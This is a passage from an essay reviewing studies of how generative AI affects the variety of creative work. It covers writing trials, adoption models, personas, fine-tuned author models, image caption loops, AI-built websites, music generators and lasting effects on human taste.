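People also need a reason to depart from what AI offers. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* describes two randomised trials that varied the reward. In one, 200 people wrote stories of 250 to 350 words, and in the other, 400 people wrote short pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group had a chat assistant, GPT-5 mini, which they had to consult at least once but could otherwise use as they liked. The researchers told half the participants that bonuses would go to the most original entries, and the other half that bonuses would depend on technical quality.

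Most people with the assistant asked it for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very alike, and many of the stories began with the narrator waking up. Across the embedding measures, the first AI drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts that people finally submitted. To find out how much of the extra sameness remained, the researchers calculated

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{final}} - S_{\text{unaided}}}{S_{\text{draft}} - S_{\text{unaided}}}$$

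where each $S$ is the average pairwise similarity of a group's texts. If $R$ is 1, people removed none of the extra sameness in the AI drafts. If it is 0, their final texts were as varied as those of people working alone. One widely used encoder gave these results for the camera pitches:

| Reward | Extra similarity of AI drafts | Extra similarity of final pitches | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
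| Originality | 0.157 | 0.030 | 19% |
| Technical quality | 0.173 | 0.117 | 68% |

Each share has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points, but five other encoders showed the same pattern. Across all six, 15% to 31% of the extra sameness remained when the reward was for originality, and 42% to 68% when it was for quality. In the smaller story trial, the reward made less difference, and the difference could have been due to chance.

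People offered a bonus for originality kept using the assistant but copied less from it. The researchers could trace 67% of the text in the typical pitch to AI, compared with 87% when the bonus was for quality. Better prompting seems to have mattered less. In the story trial, people rewarded for originality spent up to 50% longer writing prompts, without a matching gain in variety. The researchers conclude that much of the recovered variety came from people's own edits.

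Writers who copied little from the AI produced stories about as varied as those of people without AI. However, they chose how much to copy, so their writing may have been more distinctive to begin with. People with more experience of using AI for writing tended to copy more.

Competition may explain part of the result, because only the top quarter of entries could win an originality bonus, whereas anyone who met the standard could win a quality bonus. In publishing, a novelist trying to stand out among many submissions faces something like the originality bonus, while a copywriter whose client checks only for clear, accurate text faces something like the quality bonus.

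### When more people adopt the same tool

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, model how variety changes as more of a group adopts one AI agent. If a share $x$ of people use it, two works picked at random may both be unaided, may both be AI-assisted, or may be one of each. The average difference between works is therefore

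$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_H + 2x(1-x)\,D_M + x^2 D_A$$

where $D_H$ is the average difference between two unaided works, $D_A$ between two AI-assisted works, and $D_M$ between one of each. The simple arithmetic about a magazine's contributors, in which only pairs of AI users became more alike, assumed that $D_M$ equals $D_H$. If $D_M$ is larger, variety rises before it falls. With invented values of 0.6 for $D_H$, 0.7 for $D_M$ and 0.3 for $D_A$, the formula gives:

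| Share using AI | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The first AI-assisted stories add variety because they differ from the existing ones. As adoption grows, any two stories are more likely to both be AI-assisted, and so to resemble each other. A magazine that tried the tool with a fifth of its contributors could accurately report a gain in variety, then lose half its variety once everyone used it.

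Nguyen and colleagues measured these quantities on two short tasks. People either proposed a one-sentence explanation for something odd, such as stars vanishing one by one, or wrote a story of three to five sentences that included three given words. When everyone used a single model, variety generally fell as adoption rose, and fastest when people copied its answer.

The exception was when AI supplied a few ideas, each three to five words long, and people wrote the final text. At full adoption, the explanations were more varied than those of people without AI, and the stories were only slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas and AI wrote the text, variety was lower on both tasks. Li and colleagues found that human plans preserved more variety than human drafts, which seems to contradict this result, but in their chains AI revised the human drafts twice, whereas here the human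 text was final.

The result is harder to reconcile with Dong and Yakura's experiment, in which AI-supplied metaphors made people's work more alike. One possible reason is that a short phrase leaves the writer more to invent than a finished metaphor does.

Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the single model with a mixture of five models, each answering as a randomly chosen persona. When people copied the answers, the mixture raised variety by 44% of the human-only level for explanations and 46% for stories. When people wrote from AI ideas, it changed variety by −2% for explanations and +8% for stories.

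In a separate check that didn't rely on embeddings, three people sorted batches of 20 explanations into groups that shared an idea. Explanations that people had written without AI formed 7.5 groups on average, while those from GPT-5.4 formed 1.8 and those from a mixture of ten other models with personas formed 7.2.

The adoption curves come from mixing works that the researchers had collected separately, so they don't show people deciding whether to use AI. In a further test that let people choose, half of those offered a ready-made AI answer accepted it, and the group's variety was 84% of the human-only level, close to the 83% that the mixing method gave. But these people took part in only one session. Over several years, writers who noticed that magazines were full of stories about lighthouse keepers might start avoiding the subject, and the formula can't predict this because it treats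 $D_H$, $D_M$ and $D_A$ as fixed.

### The effort of explaining what you want

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, offer an explanation of who accepts AI's first answer and who doesn't. Their model puts each person's preferred version of a work at a point, $\theta$, on a scale. The typical preference is $\mu$, which is also what the AI produces by default. If the user sends a message, $s$, about what they want, the AI returns

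$$\kappa s + (1-\kappa)\mu$$

where $\kappa$ runs from 0, for no explanation, towards 1, for a perfectly precise one. The message matches the user's preference on average but includes some error, which shrinks as $\kappa$ rises. The user picks $\kappa$ to make the following total as small as possible:

$$\text{expected squared distance from } \theta \; - \; \frac{\lambda}{2} \ln(1-\kappa)$$

The second part is the effort of explaining, and $\lambda$ sets how much the user minds it. Each halving of the remaining pull towards the typical version takes the same effort, so removing it completely would take infinite effort. Alternatively, the user can work alone, which takes a fixed amount of effort and gives them exactly what they want.

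The table shows what the model predicts if preferences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, $\lambda$ is 1 and working alone costs 1.1.

| Distance of preferred work from typical | Best choice | Average distance of result from typical | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Accept the default | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | Accept the default | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 | Explain | 1.07 | 0.40 |
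| 2.0 | Work alone | 2.0 | 0 |

With these values, about 61% of people accept the default, 33% explain themselves and 6% work alone. The person at 0.8 loses more of their own taste than the more unusual person at 1.5. Castro and colleagues show that, in general, the people who lose the most are those just short of the point where explaining becomes worthwhile. An editor with a mild preference for quiet endings, for example, might accept the usual reconciliation scene every time because no single scene is worth arguing over.

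The model also suggests ways to protect variety. If everyone uses the AI, making preferences easier to communicate makes the results more varied. The option to work alone matters more if companies train each new AI on the previous one's output. In that case, if everyone has to use the AI and there is a limit to how unusual preferences can be, the results eventually become identical. If people can opt out, those with the most unusual preferences will, and their work puts some variety back into the training data.

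The camera-pitch trial fits the model reasonably well, because a reward for originality gives people more to lose by settling for the typical answer. But the model has only one kind of effort, which covers both prompting and editing, and in the trials editing seems to have done more than prompting to increase variety. The model also assumes that people know what they want before they start. Murch, who judges scenes only after a full assembly, could hardly describe his preferred version to an AI in advance.

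### Ten imaginary authors

Another approach is to vary the tool so that even people who accept its suggestions receive different ones. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, repeated Doshi and Hauser's story experiment with ideas from ten AI personas. One persona was Carlos from the Caribbean, who loved comedy and technology and whose plots about other planets included a floating hotel drifting into space and aliens who communicated with balloon animals.

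Each persona produced 30 plots. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, plots from different personas averaged 82.9, compared with 87.4 for plots from the same persona. Thirty plots from Doshi and Hauser's original prompt scored 91.0. Those plots came from GPT-4 and the persona plots came from GPT-4o, so the change of model may explain some of the difference.

Wan and Kalman then analysed stories by 97 people, who could see no AI plots, one plot or up to five. In the original experiment, access to AI ideas had made the stories slightly more alike. In the new one, similarity to the group's average was 0.49 points lower with one plot and 0.36 points lower with up to five than with none. Both differences could be due to chance, but the margins of error make increases as large as the original ones unlikely. In one analysis, people with a single plot wrote more varied stories than people without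 AI, but a more cautious analysis did not confirm this.

Wan and Kalman describe the experiment as a proof of concept. None of their participants received ordinary AI ideas, so the evidence that personas made the difference depends on a comparison with an experiment by other researchers with different participants. Wan and Kalman also assigned plots at random. If writers chose their own personas and most picked Carlos, their stories could become alike, with balloon animals as common as lighthouses. The same could happen if most Eddie AI users picked the same imitation film-maker.

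### Models trained on one author

Fine-tuning changes the model itself rather than only giving it instructions, as a persona does. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from leading creative-writing programmes, and three language models imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. Judges compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them.

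When the models had only instructions and examples in the prompt, expert judges preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. When the models were fine-tuned on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. Judges without literary training preferred the AI writing in both cases. The experts were the 28 people who had written the human passages, so they had no obvious reason to favour the AI passages.

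This is strong evidence against the claim that AI can produce only an average of everything it has read. A model fine-tuned on Ottessa Moshfegh's books, for example, tends towards what is typical of Moshfegh, which is far from typical of fiction in general. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human writers, who also had to imitate someone else instead of using their own voices.

The judges assessed the quality of individual passages and their faithfulness to the author's style, so the experiment doesn't show how varied many writers' work would be as a group. Fifty writers using models of fifty different authors might produce very varied stories. If all fifty used the Moshfegh model, their stories would probably sound more alike than if each writer had used an ordinary chatbot in a different way. Moshfegh might also write something quite different next year, but there is no reason to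 expect a model of her existing books to change in the same way.

### A selector trained on one editor

An editor could apply the same idea to selection by training a selector on a magazine's records to score the stories the editor accepted above those the editor rejected. In the earlier example, with 20 units of shared taste, 50 of private taste and 30 of noise, a selector that captured shared taste perfectly would correlate with one editor's ratings at √0.20, or 0.45. One that also captured that editor's private taste perfectly would reach √0.70, or 0.84. Real selectors would fall short of both figures, especially if they had only a few hundred decisions to learn from.

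If five magazines each trained a selector on their own editor's past decisions, they could stay quite different. Each magazine might still become narrower, partly because a record of decisions leaves out the reasons for them. An editor may turn down a good ghost story because the issue already has two, and a selector that learns only from the rejection may mark down ghost stories in general. The selector would also pick up an editor's prejudice against stories set abroad, and might hide from the editor the one story good enough to overcome it.

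Tastes also change. Hume's young man preferred Ovid, but might prefer Tacitus at fifty. A selector trained on his early choices would keep recommending Ovid. Retraining it on his recent choices wouldn't help much if its shortlists had contained only Ovid, because he couldn't have chosen anything else. Castro and colleagues cite a simulation by Chaney and colleagues in which training a recommender on choices shaped by earlier recommendations made users' behaviour more alike.

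The editor can weaken the loop by reading some of the submissions the selector rejects. Suppose the selector shortlists 20 of 200 submissions, and an assistant mixes in five picked at random from the other 180 without saying which they are. After 12 issues, the editor has read 60 rejected stories. If six of them deserved a place on the shortlist, the selector is probably rejecting about 18 such stories per issue, although with so small a sample the true number could easily be anywhere from 8 to 36. Those six stories are also especially useful for retraining the selector, because they show where the editor's taste differs from the selector's model of it.

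## Evidence from images, design and music

Most experiments on AI and variety have used short pieces of writing, though de Rooij and Biskjaer found no strong evidence that results differ for visual art. The evidence beyond writing is harder to interpret because the best-known study of images involves no people, and most of the others have no group that did the same task without AI.

### A loop of pictures and captions

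For *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected two AI models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a written prompt, LLaVA described the picture in no more than 50 words, and Stable Diffusion drew a new picture from that description. The loop continued for 100 rounds. One run began with a prompt about a prime minister studying strategy documents during fragile peace talks. Early pictures showed a politician with a newspaper, and later ones showed people reading in a library. The library grew steadily grander, and the run ended with an empty, luxurious room decorated in red.

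The researchers ran 100 very different starting prompts at seven levels of randomness, for a total of 700 runs. The final descriptions had little to do with the starting prompts. The average cosine distance between a run's final description and its own starting prompt was between 0.85 and 0.87, almost as large as the distance of about 0.90 between different starting prompts. More randomness in the captions made the pictures change more from round to round, but the runs still ended in the same kinds of scene.

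Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors. They call the results "visual elevator music". Lighthouses were also common in the AI short stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected from quite different models.

The paper's claim that all the runs reached nearly identical pictures is too strong. The sorting method divides any collection into groups, and the researchers chose 12 because adding more made little improvement. One group covers sports and action, and another covers both domestic scenes and food, so two pictures in the same group can differ a lot. Sorting the starting prompts in the same way would help show how much of the grouping came from the loop.

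The drift itself is easier to explain. Suppose that in each round, a picture with a person in it has a 10% chance of losing the person, because the caption leaves them out. An empty scene has a 1% chance of gaining one. If $p_t$ is the chance that the picture contains a person after $t$ rounds, then

$$p_{t+1} = 0.9\,p_t + 0.01\,(1 - p_t)$$

A run that starts with a prime minister has a 90% chance of showing a person after one round, 18% after 20 rounds and 9% after 100. A run that starts with an empty room also has a 9% chance of showing a person after 100 rounds. The starting picture stops affecting the result because each round depends only on the one before, and the end result depends on how often the models drop people and how often they add them.

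If an artist checked every picture and asked for another whenever the person had disappeared, each round would take an average of 1.1 attempts, and the person would still be there after 100 rounds. Artists can also rewrite the prompt, go back to an earlier version or stop after two rounds. A loop without human involvement can therefore show what the models tend to lose and add, but not what artists make with them. Some of the drift could still go unnoticed, because an artist who cares only about keeping the prime minister might not see that the strategy documents have gone.

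People's versions also drift when they can't check the original. Hintze and colleagues cite experiments going back to Frederic Bartlett's in 1932, in which people passed stories or pictures along a chain from memory and gradually turned them into more familiar forms. They also cite drawing experiments in which feedback between people counteracted this kind of simplification. No human chain did exactly the same task as the AI models, so nobody knows which would have drifted faster.

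Elgammal, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, accepts in *‘Visual elevator music’* (2026) that most people don't use AI in this way, but regards the loop as a diagnostic tool. He points out that the pictures became generic without any retraining on AI output, which many critics had treated as the main danger. He also argues that images still tend toward the generic when people write the prompts and choose among the results. That is plausible, since people can choose only from what the generator offers. But an experiment without people can't support his conclusion that cultural stagnation is already happening.

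*Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (2026) analyses a more realistic setting, the daily "remix parties" held since April 2024 on Artbreeder, a website for making AI art. For each party, the site posts one picture, and users remix it or one another's entries. An AI model still makes new pictures from earlier ones, but people choose which pictures to remix. People can also supply the initial idea. In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, adding a person's idea to an otherwise basic prompt raised the creativity of AI images almost to the level of work by people who weren't artists. That result concerns how creative the images were, not how much they differed from one another.

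The choice of model also affected the loop. Hintze and colleagues combined four image generators with four captioning models and ran each pair 40 times. The captioning model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from round to round, and the generator for 0.2%. Much of the narrowing may therefore happen when a model reduces a picture to 50 words. The researchers considered longer captions, but found that embeddings of long and short texts weren't comparable, a problem Liu and Shu later measured in Reddit comments.

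These were fairly small open models, but a newer commercial one also repeats certain images. *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a test of how image models depict abstract ideas, shows three pictures of marriage and three of freedom by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Wedding rings and hearts recur in the pictures of marriage, and open arms or released birds in those of freedom. Other models depicted the same ideas differently. The examples are too few to measure variety, but they suggest that an illustrator who wants to avoid rings and hearts could try another model.

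### Artists who adopted image generators

The earliest large study of artists, *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest because it covers the first popular image generators. Zhou and Lee analysed more than 4 million works by over 50,000 members of an art-sharing platform, about 5,800 of whom were known to use AI. They compared how artists' work changed after they adopted AI with how non-adopters' work changed over the same period.

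Adopters posted about seven extra works in the first month and 15 in the second, then their output settled at a lower level, still above where it started. By the sixth month, the share of views that led to a "favourite" had risen from 2% to 3%. The average work became less novel in both subject and visual style. The most novel subjects became somewhat more novel, but even the most unusual styles moved closer to the rest. Zhou and Lee suggest that artists were sharing specialised versions of the models and following similar recipes for prompts.

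In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) asked whether the larger output contained more new ideas in total. They followed 31,076 creators from August 2021 to December 2023 and matched AI users with similar artists who didn't use AI. Because visual style depends heavily on the model, they converted each work into a written description of its subject and then embedded the description.

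Each work in their measure is like a pin on a board, with similar subjects close together and a rubber band stretched around all the pins. The works that touch the band form the frontier, and a work with a sufficiently unusual subject pushes the frontier outwards. Midjourney's release in February 2022 had no immediate effect on the frontier. After Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in October, the frontier of AI users' work grew faster than that of the matched artists. Zhou and colleagues think this was partly because people could modify Stable Diffusion and train it on niche subjects.

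Artists who post more work will usually cover a wider range of subjects, even if they choose those subjects at random. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation as if AI users had posted no more than other artists. AI users had an average of 2.2% more frontier works than the matched artists at their real output, but 2.1% fewer at equal output. AI helped them reach new subjects by letting them make more attempts, and the researchers found no sign that it helped in any other way.

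This can leave an editor worse off even though the platform has gained. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 works a month, of which 100 (1%) are highly novel. With AI, it receives 15,000, of which 120 (0.8%) are highly novel. An editor who has time to look at 1,000 works chosen at random used to see about ten highly novel ones and now sees about eight. An AI selector could help find the novel works the editor misses, unless it marks down unusual work, as some aesthetic predictors and reward models do.

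The frontier works also came from a wider range of people. Before AI, the most prolific tenth of adopters made nearly 35% of their group's frontier works, but by the end of 2023 they made about 23%. Among artists who didn't use AI, the top tenth made more than 30% throughout. Artists who had explored few subjects increased their output most, while those who had explored widely kept working at about the same rate.

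A growing frontier doesn't mean that works differ more from one another, because works inside it can become more alike without moving it. The measure also misses new combinations of familiar things. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Picasso's use of African art, which could lie well inside the frontier. Their artists were mostly hobbyists who had chosen whether to use AI, and some may not have disclosed it. The main results held when the researchers assumed that up to 30% of the supposed non-users were secretly using AI. Because the study compared AI users with matched artists, it is stronger evidence than the captioning loop about what people do with image generators.

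### Websites built by instructing an AI

People who ask AI to build a website hand over more decisions than most of these artists did. In the study of 73 business websites by Boussioux and colleagues, graduate students described what they wanted to an AI tool, usually Lovable, which wrote the code. Each request produced one finished page, so the students had no alternatives to compare. The businesses included taco trucks, a Ugandan consultancy and wedding photographers. The marking scheme rewarded original design that avoided "generic AI aesthetics".

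The study had no comparison group, and the students shared influences besides AI. They had the same teacher, lectures, examples and assignment, and some pasted the assignment's wording into their prompts.

The researchers took a screenshot of each homepage and encoded it with DINOv3, a model that represents images by their content and structure. The average cosine similarity between two pages was 0.228. The typical page had a similarity of 0.49 with its closest match, and the most similar pair, at 0.86, were the homepages of two IT consultancies. Nobody has yet compared these figures with human judgements, so they can't be read as percentages of how similar the pages would look to a person.

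The researchers also estimated the effective number of designs with a measure called the Vendi score. For $n$ pages with embeddings $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ of length one, the version they used is

$$V = \frac{n^2}{\sum_i \sum_j (x_i \cdot x_j)^2}$$

$V$ was 12, on a scale where 73 would mean the 73 pages had nothing in common and 1 would mean they were all identical. If every pair had exactly the average similarity of 0.228, with no clusters, $V$ would still be only about 15. Most of the fall from 73 to 12 therefore reflects a mild resemblance across the whole set, rather than students copying a dozen templates. Small-business homepages built by hand would probably share some of that resemblance, since they too need a heading, a description of what the business sells and a way to get in touch.

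Boussioux and colleagues contrast the 12 designs with 21.6 effective types of business. This comparison may overstate the narrowing, because the business figure is calculated as if any two types had nothing in common, even a bakery and a coffee shop.

The details of the pages are more persuasive. One standard grouping put 64 of the 73 sites into six house styles, although other reasonable settings gave between three and 12 styles. The most common style, a large banner above a grid of identical cards, appeared on 21 sites, including those of two IT firms, a barber and a credit-card rewards app. More than half the sites used one of two typefaces, Playfair Display or Cormorant Garamond, for their headings. Knowing a business's sector removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about which house style it would get.

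Nine screen recordings suggest how this happened. Students began by asking for content and features, but later they mostly asked for small adjustments, such as making a page more modern. Only 15 of their 440 spoken judgements of the AI's work mentioned originality. These counts are provisional because an AI model did the first round of coding and people had not finished checking it.

Students couldn't easily tell whether their own sites were distinctive. On average they rated their control over the work at 67 out of 100, but these ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much a site differed from the others. The margin of error runs from −0.20 to 0.32, so a weak relationship remains possible. The low correlation is not surprising, because a student who has seen only one site doesn't know how many others have the same cards and typefaces.

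In the camera-pitch experiment, a bonus for originality removed most of the extra similarity among AI drafts. The students in the website study also had a reason to be original, yet many of their pages looked alike. The two results may be compatible, because most people find it easier to rewrite a sentence than to redesign a page.

### What music models produce

With music, researchers can ask about features that listeners recognise, such as silence and the choice of instruments. Keating, Schaffer and colleagues (2026), in *MadLibs*, generated 10,000 prompts with each of five methods:

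- a blank prompt, repeated 10,000 times
- combinations of a mood, a style and an instrument, such as "tense lo-fi hip hop featuring acoustic guitar", with 64 possible prompts
- templates taken from real descriptions of music, filled with other musical words
- sentence patterns drawn in proportion to how often they occur in those descriptions
- patterns that also preserve some of the grammatical relationships between words

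The researchers gave the prompts to three open models, MusicGen, ACE-Step and DiffRhythm, and asked only for instrumental music. They compared the results with 10,000 human-made tracks from Jamendo, a collection of freely licensed music, and, for some measures, with a smaller set of Jamendo tracks that have written descriptions.

For a numerical feature such as tempo, the study measured the difference between two sets of tracks as the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 40% of one model's tracks and 70% of another's are slower than some tempo, the gap at that tempo is 0.3. The average difference between prompting methods was typically 36% as large as the average difference between models, or 49% with the blank prompts included. The model therefore had more influence on the overall mix of music than the prompting method did.

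Individual prompts could still have a large effect. Suppose half the prompts in each method specify piano and half specify guitar, and a model always uses the specified instrument. Every method will produce the same mix of instruments, so changing the method will appear to have no effect, even though each prompt determines the instrument. The comparison shows that richer random prompts didn't make a model's output much broader. A composer with a particular sound in mind could have considerably more control than that suggests.

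The results for silence differed sharply between models. Keating and colleagues counted as silence any stretch of at least 30 milliseconds in which the sound stayed below a fixed, very low level.

| | Human-made tracks | ACE-Step | DiffRhythm | MusicGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks with any silence | 7.2% | 9.1% | 8.4% | 0.3% |
| Average longest silence (milliseconds) | 135 | 37 | 309 | 0.35 |

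The paper's summary lists missing silence among the faults of these models, but only MusicGen has that fault, partly because its clips lasted 30 seconds and the other two models' clips lasted 90. If silences are equally likely throughout a track, cutting DiffRhythm's tracks to 30 seconds would lower its figure from 8.4% to about 3%, which is still far above MusicGen's 0.3%.

The tempo results also give critics little support. Keating and colleagues counted bars per minute and kept only the remainder after dividing by 60, so 70 and 130 both became 10. On this measure, the models' tempos were at least as varied as those of human-made music, and MusicGen's were more evenly spread. However, the measure treats tempos exactly 60 bars per minute apart as the same, so it could fail to show that a model avoids very slow or very fast music.

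Instruments provide clearer evidence of narrowing. All three models made tracks with very few instruments more than 2.5 times as often as human musicians did, and two of the three rarely made tracks with very many. Piano, drums and bass guitar took up a larger share of the generated music than of the Jamendo tracks. Common keys such as C major and G major were also overrepresented, and ACE-Step almost never used some other keys. In all three models, the way loudness varied was more uniform from track to track.

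The average cosine distance between audio embeddings of two human-made tracks was 0.61, compared with 0.52 for DiffRhythm, 0.42 for MusicGen and 0.33 for ACE-Step, which was the newest model and the best at following prompts. These gaps probably overstate how much less varied the generated music is, because one-fifth of the generated tracks came from the same blank prompt, and the human-made set included songs with singers, whose voices add variety that an instrumental can't have.

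Keating and colleagues' results fit several model-specific styles better than a single shared one, although the researchers warn of a new musical monoculture. For example, DiffRhythm and MusicGen often produced synthesisers and electric guitars, while ACE-Step rarely did. How much this protects variety depends on how evenly users are spread across the models. Two musicians chosen at random would use the same model 33% of the time if three models had equal shares of users, and 54% of the time if the shares were 70%, 20% and 10%.

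### Regional genres that drift toward pop

In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial music systems, Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion, on styles from 79 countries. They used Google's Gemini to turn profiles of about 9,300 real artists into style descriptions and new lyrics. The systems produced more than 73,000 tracks from these descriptions and lyrics, and the researchers compared the tracks with about 93,000 real recordings.

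One of their measures, the Fréchet audio distance, compares two sets of tracks by their average position and their spread. For a single musical feature, with averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, it reduces to

$$F = (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$$

The ghazal is a tradition of sung poetry popular in South Asia. Suppose real ghazals average 10 on some feature, real pop songs 0 and AI ghazals 4, all with the same spread. The squared difference between the averages is then 36 for AI and real ghazals but only 16 for AI ghazals and pop, so the AI ghazals resemble pop more than the music they are meant to imitate.

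Solak and colleagues took the six regional genres that the AI systems handled worst and compared the AI versions with real recordings of the same genre and with real pop and rock. In five of the six, Mureka's music was closer to pop and rock than to the intended genre. Suno's opera and ghazals were also closer to real pop. Music from Udio and Riffusion drifted less towards pop and rock, so a musician who wanted a ghazal could get noticeably different results by changing systems.

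The six worst genres show how far the drift can go, but not how common it is. Southern hip hop and K-pop, which have large audiences and plenty of recordings online, did nearly as well as mainstream styles. Australian pub rock did badly, so the problem isn't confined to poorer countries. There was still a clear regional pattern. Across three encoders, the distance between Udio's music and real recordings was 1.7 to 3.2 times as large for sub-Saharan Africa as for North America. The encoders may represent unfamiliar music less accurately, which could account for some of that difference.

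This is evidence that genres are becoming more alike in AI music, but not that tracks within each genre are. In the ghazal example, the gap between the averages for ghazals and pop shrank from 10 to 4, while the ghazals varied among themselves as much as before. A playlist of music from many countries would become less varied, but a playlist of only ghazals might not, even though its tracks would sound less like ghazals.

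### Working musicians and AI selection

Most people use the commercial systems, but there is little evidence on how varied their music is. Keating and colleagues wanted to include Google's Lyria, but limits on automated access prevented them from testing it on the same scale. Solak and colleagues tested commercial systems on a large scale, but measured how far the outputs were from real music rather than how much they varied. For *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music*, Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues (2025) collected 101,953 songs that people had made with Suno and Udio in 2024, but analysed the prompts, tags and lyrics instead of the sound.

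Their account of Udio suggests one way variety might disappear before the model generates any music. The system converts a user's prompt into tags unless the user turns this off, and it replaces the names of real artists with generic tags. Two people who name different singers with similar styles could therefore give the model much the same instructions.

Little is known about professionals, although many already use these tools. Casini and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 35% of members of the German and French music-rights societies GEMA and SACEM had used AI in their work, as had 51% of those under 35. *AI-Assisted Music Production* (Ronchini, Comanducci and colleagues, 2025), the closest study of musicians at work, gave only 17 producers, with varied experience, an hour to make a piece with MusicGen and their usual software.

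Sixteen of the 17 participants said they would use such a tool when looking for ideas, the stage at which AI made people's metaphors more alike in Dong and Yakura's experiment. Several producers found that MusicGen didn't give them what they had in mind, and some changed their plans to suit its output. One said it had "redefined my project". These changes could add variety by taking producers away from their habits, or reduce it by steering them all toward the kind of music MusicGen tends to produce. The participants raised homogenisation as a concern, but Ronchini and colleagues didn't measure how similar the finished pieces were.

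None of these studies of images, websites or music tests whether an AI selector makes people's choices more alike. Researchers could test this by asking playlist editors to choose ten tracks from a pool of 200. Some editors would get human-made tracks and others AI-made ones, and half of each group would see an AI ranking. Any increase in the number of shared choices among editors who saw the ranking would be an effect of selection. If playlists from the AI-made pool sounded more alike than those from the human-made pool even without the ranking, the generator would be the cause.

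## Whether reliance on AI changes an editor's own taste

Suppose the editor of a short-story magazine uses an AI selector for five years, then loses access to it. The next time she faces 200 submissions alone, she might choose much as she did before she had the tool, choose the stories it would have picked, or find that she can no longer choose with confidence.

If the editor chooses as she did before she relied on AI, her taste has survived, even if her issues had come to look just like her rivals'. Only the other two outcomes count as erosion of taste.

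Researchers could tell the three outcomes apart if the editor rated a set of stories before she got the tool and rated the same set twice after she lost it.

| Outcome | Match with her old ratings | Match with the tool's scores | Match between her two new ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses as before | High | As before | High |
| She chooses as the tool did | Lower | Higher | High |
| She can't choose with confidence | Lower | No higher | Low |
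| Her taste changed for other reasons | Lower | No higher | High |

The table has a fourth outcome because taste also changes for ordinary reasons, as when Hume's reader moves from Ovid to Tacitus with age. Researchers would also have to ask editors how confident they are, since an editor can choose consistently and still doubt every choice.

Even an editor whose taste hadn't changed wouldn't reproduce her old ratings exactly. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026) found that people's own ratings of images varied over time by more than an AI system's error in predicting them. In the earlier example of noisy ratings, one person's two sets of scores correlated at 0.70. If the editor's new ratings correlated with her old ones at 0.50, only the drop from 0.70 to 0.50 would need explaining, because noise alone would lower the correlation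 from 1 to 0.70.

Fashions change too, so the test needs editors who never used the tool. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used a related check. Scientists rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves, and each wave included the same human-written idea, so a change in that idea's score reflected the raters and not the idea. For editors, let $A$ be the correlation between their unaided ratings and the tool's scores. The effect of using the tool is then

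$$E = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}})_{\text{users}} - (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}})_{\text{non-users}}$$

If $A$ rose from 0.30 to 0.45 among users and from 0.30 to 0.38 among non-users, $E$ would be $0.15 - 0.08 = 0.07$. More than half of the users' drift toward the tool would have happened without it.

### After the AI is gone

No study appears to have run such a test on professional editors. The closest experiments used students and online workers, and mostly asked them to produce ideas rather than choose among other people's.

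Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 students for a week. Each day the students listed unusual uses for an object in three minutes and proposed improvements to a product, such as new functions for virtual-reality glasses. Everyone worked without help on day 1. On days 2 to 6, 31 of them used ChatGPT and 30 did not. Everyone worked without help again on day 7 and in a follow-up on day 30, when they listed uses for a sponge. The table shows how similar the listed uses were within each group.

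| | Never used ChatGPT in the study | Used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2 to 6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

ChatGPT made the students' ideas more creative, but this advantage largely disappeared once they no longer had access to it. Some of the added similarity between their ideas remained. Baskan notes in *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?* that the study went viral with a much stronger claim of permanent harm.

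The results can't support that claim. The day-30 figure is based on one list of uses for one object. In a group of 31, each person's answers enter about 6% of all the pairs, so a few students with common ideas could move the average noticeably. The gap also doubled between day 7 and day 30, when a habit should have been fading. One possible reason is that students used ChatGPT on their own during those three weeks, which the design did not prevent. A second measure, the area that the ideas covered on a two-dimensional map, was the same for both groups on day 7 and smaller for the ChatGPT group on day 30.

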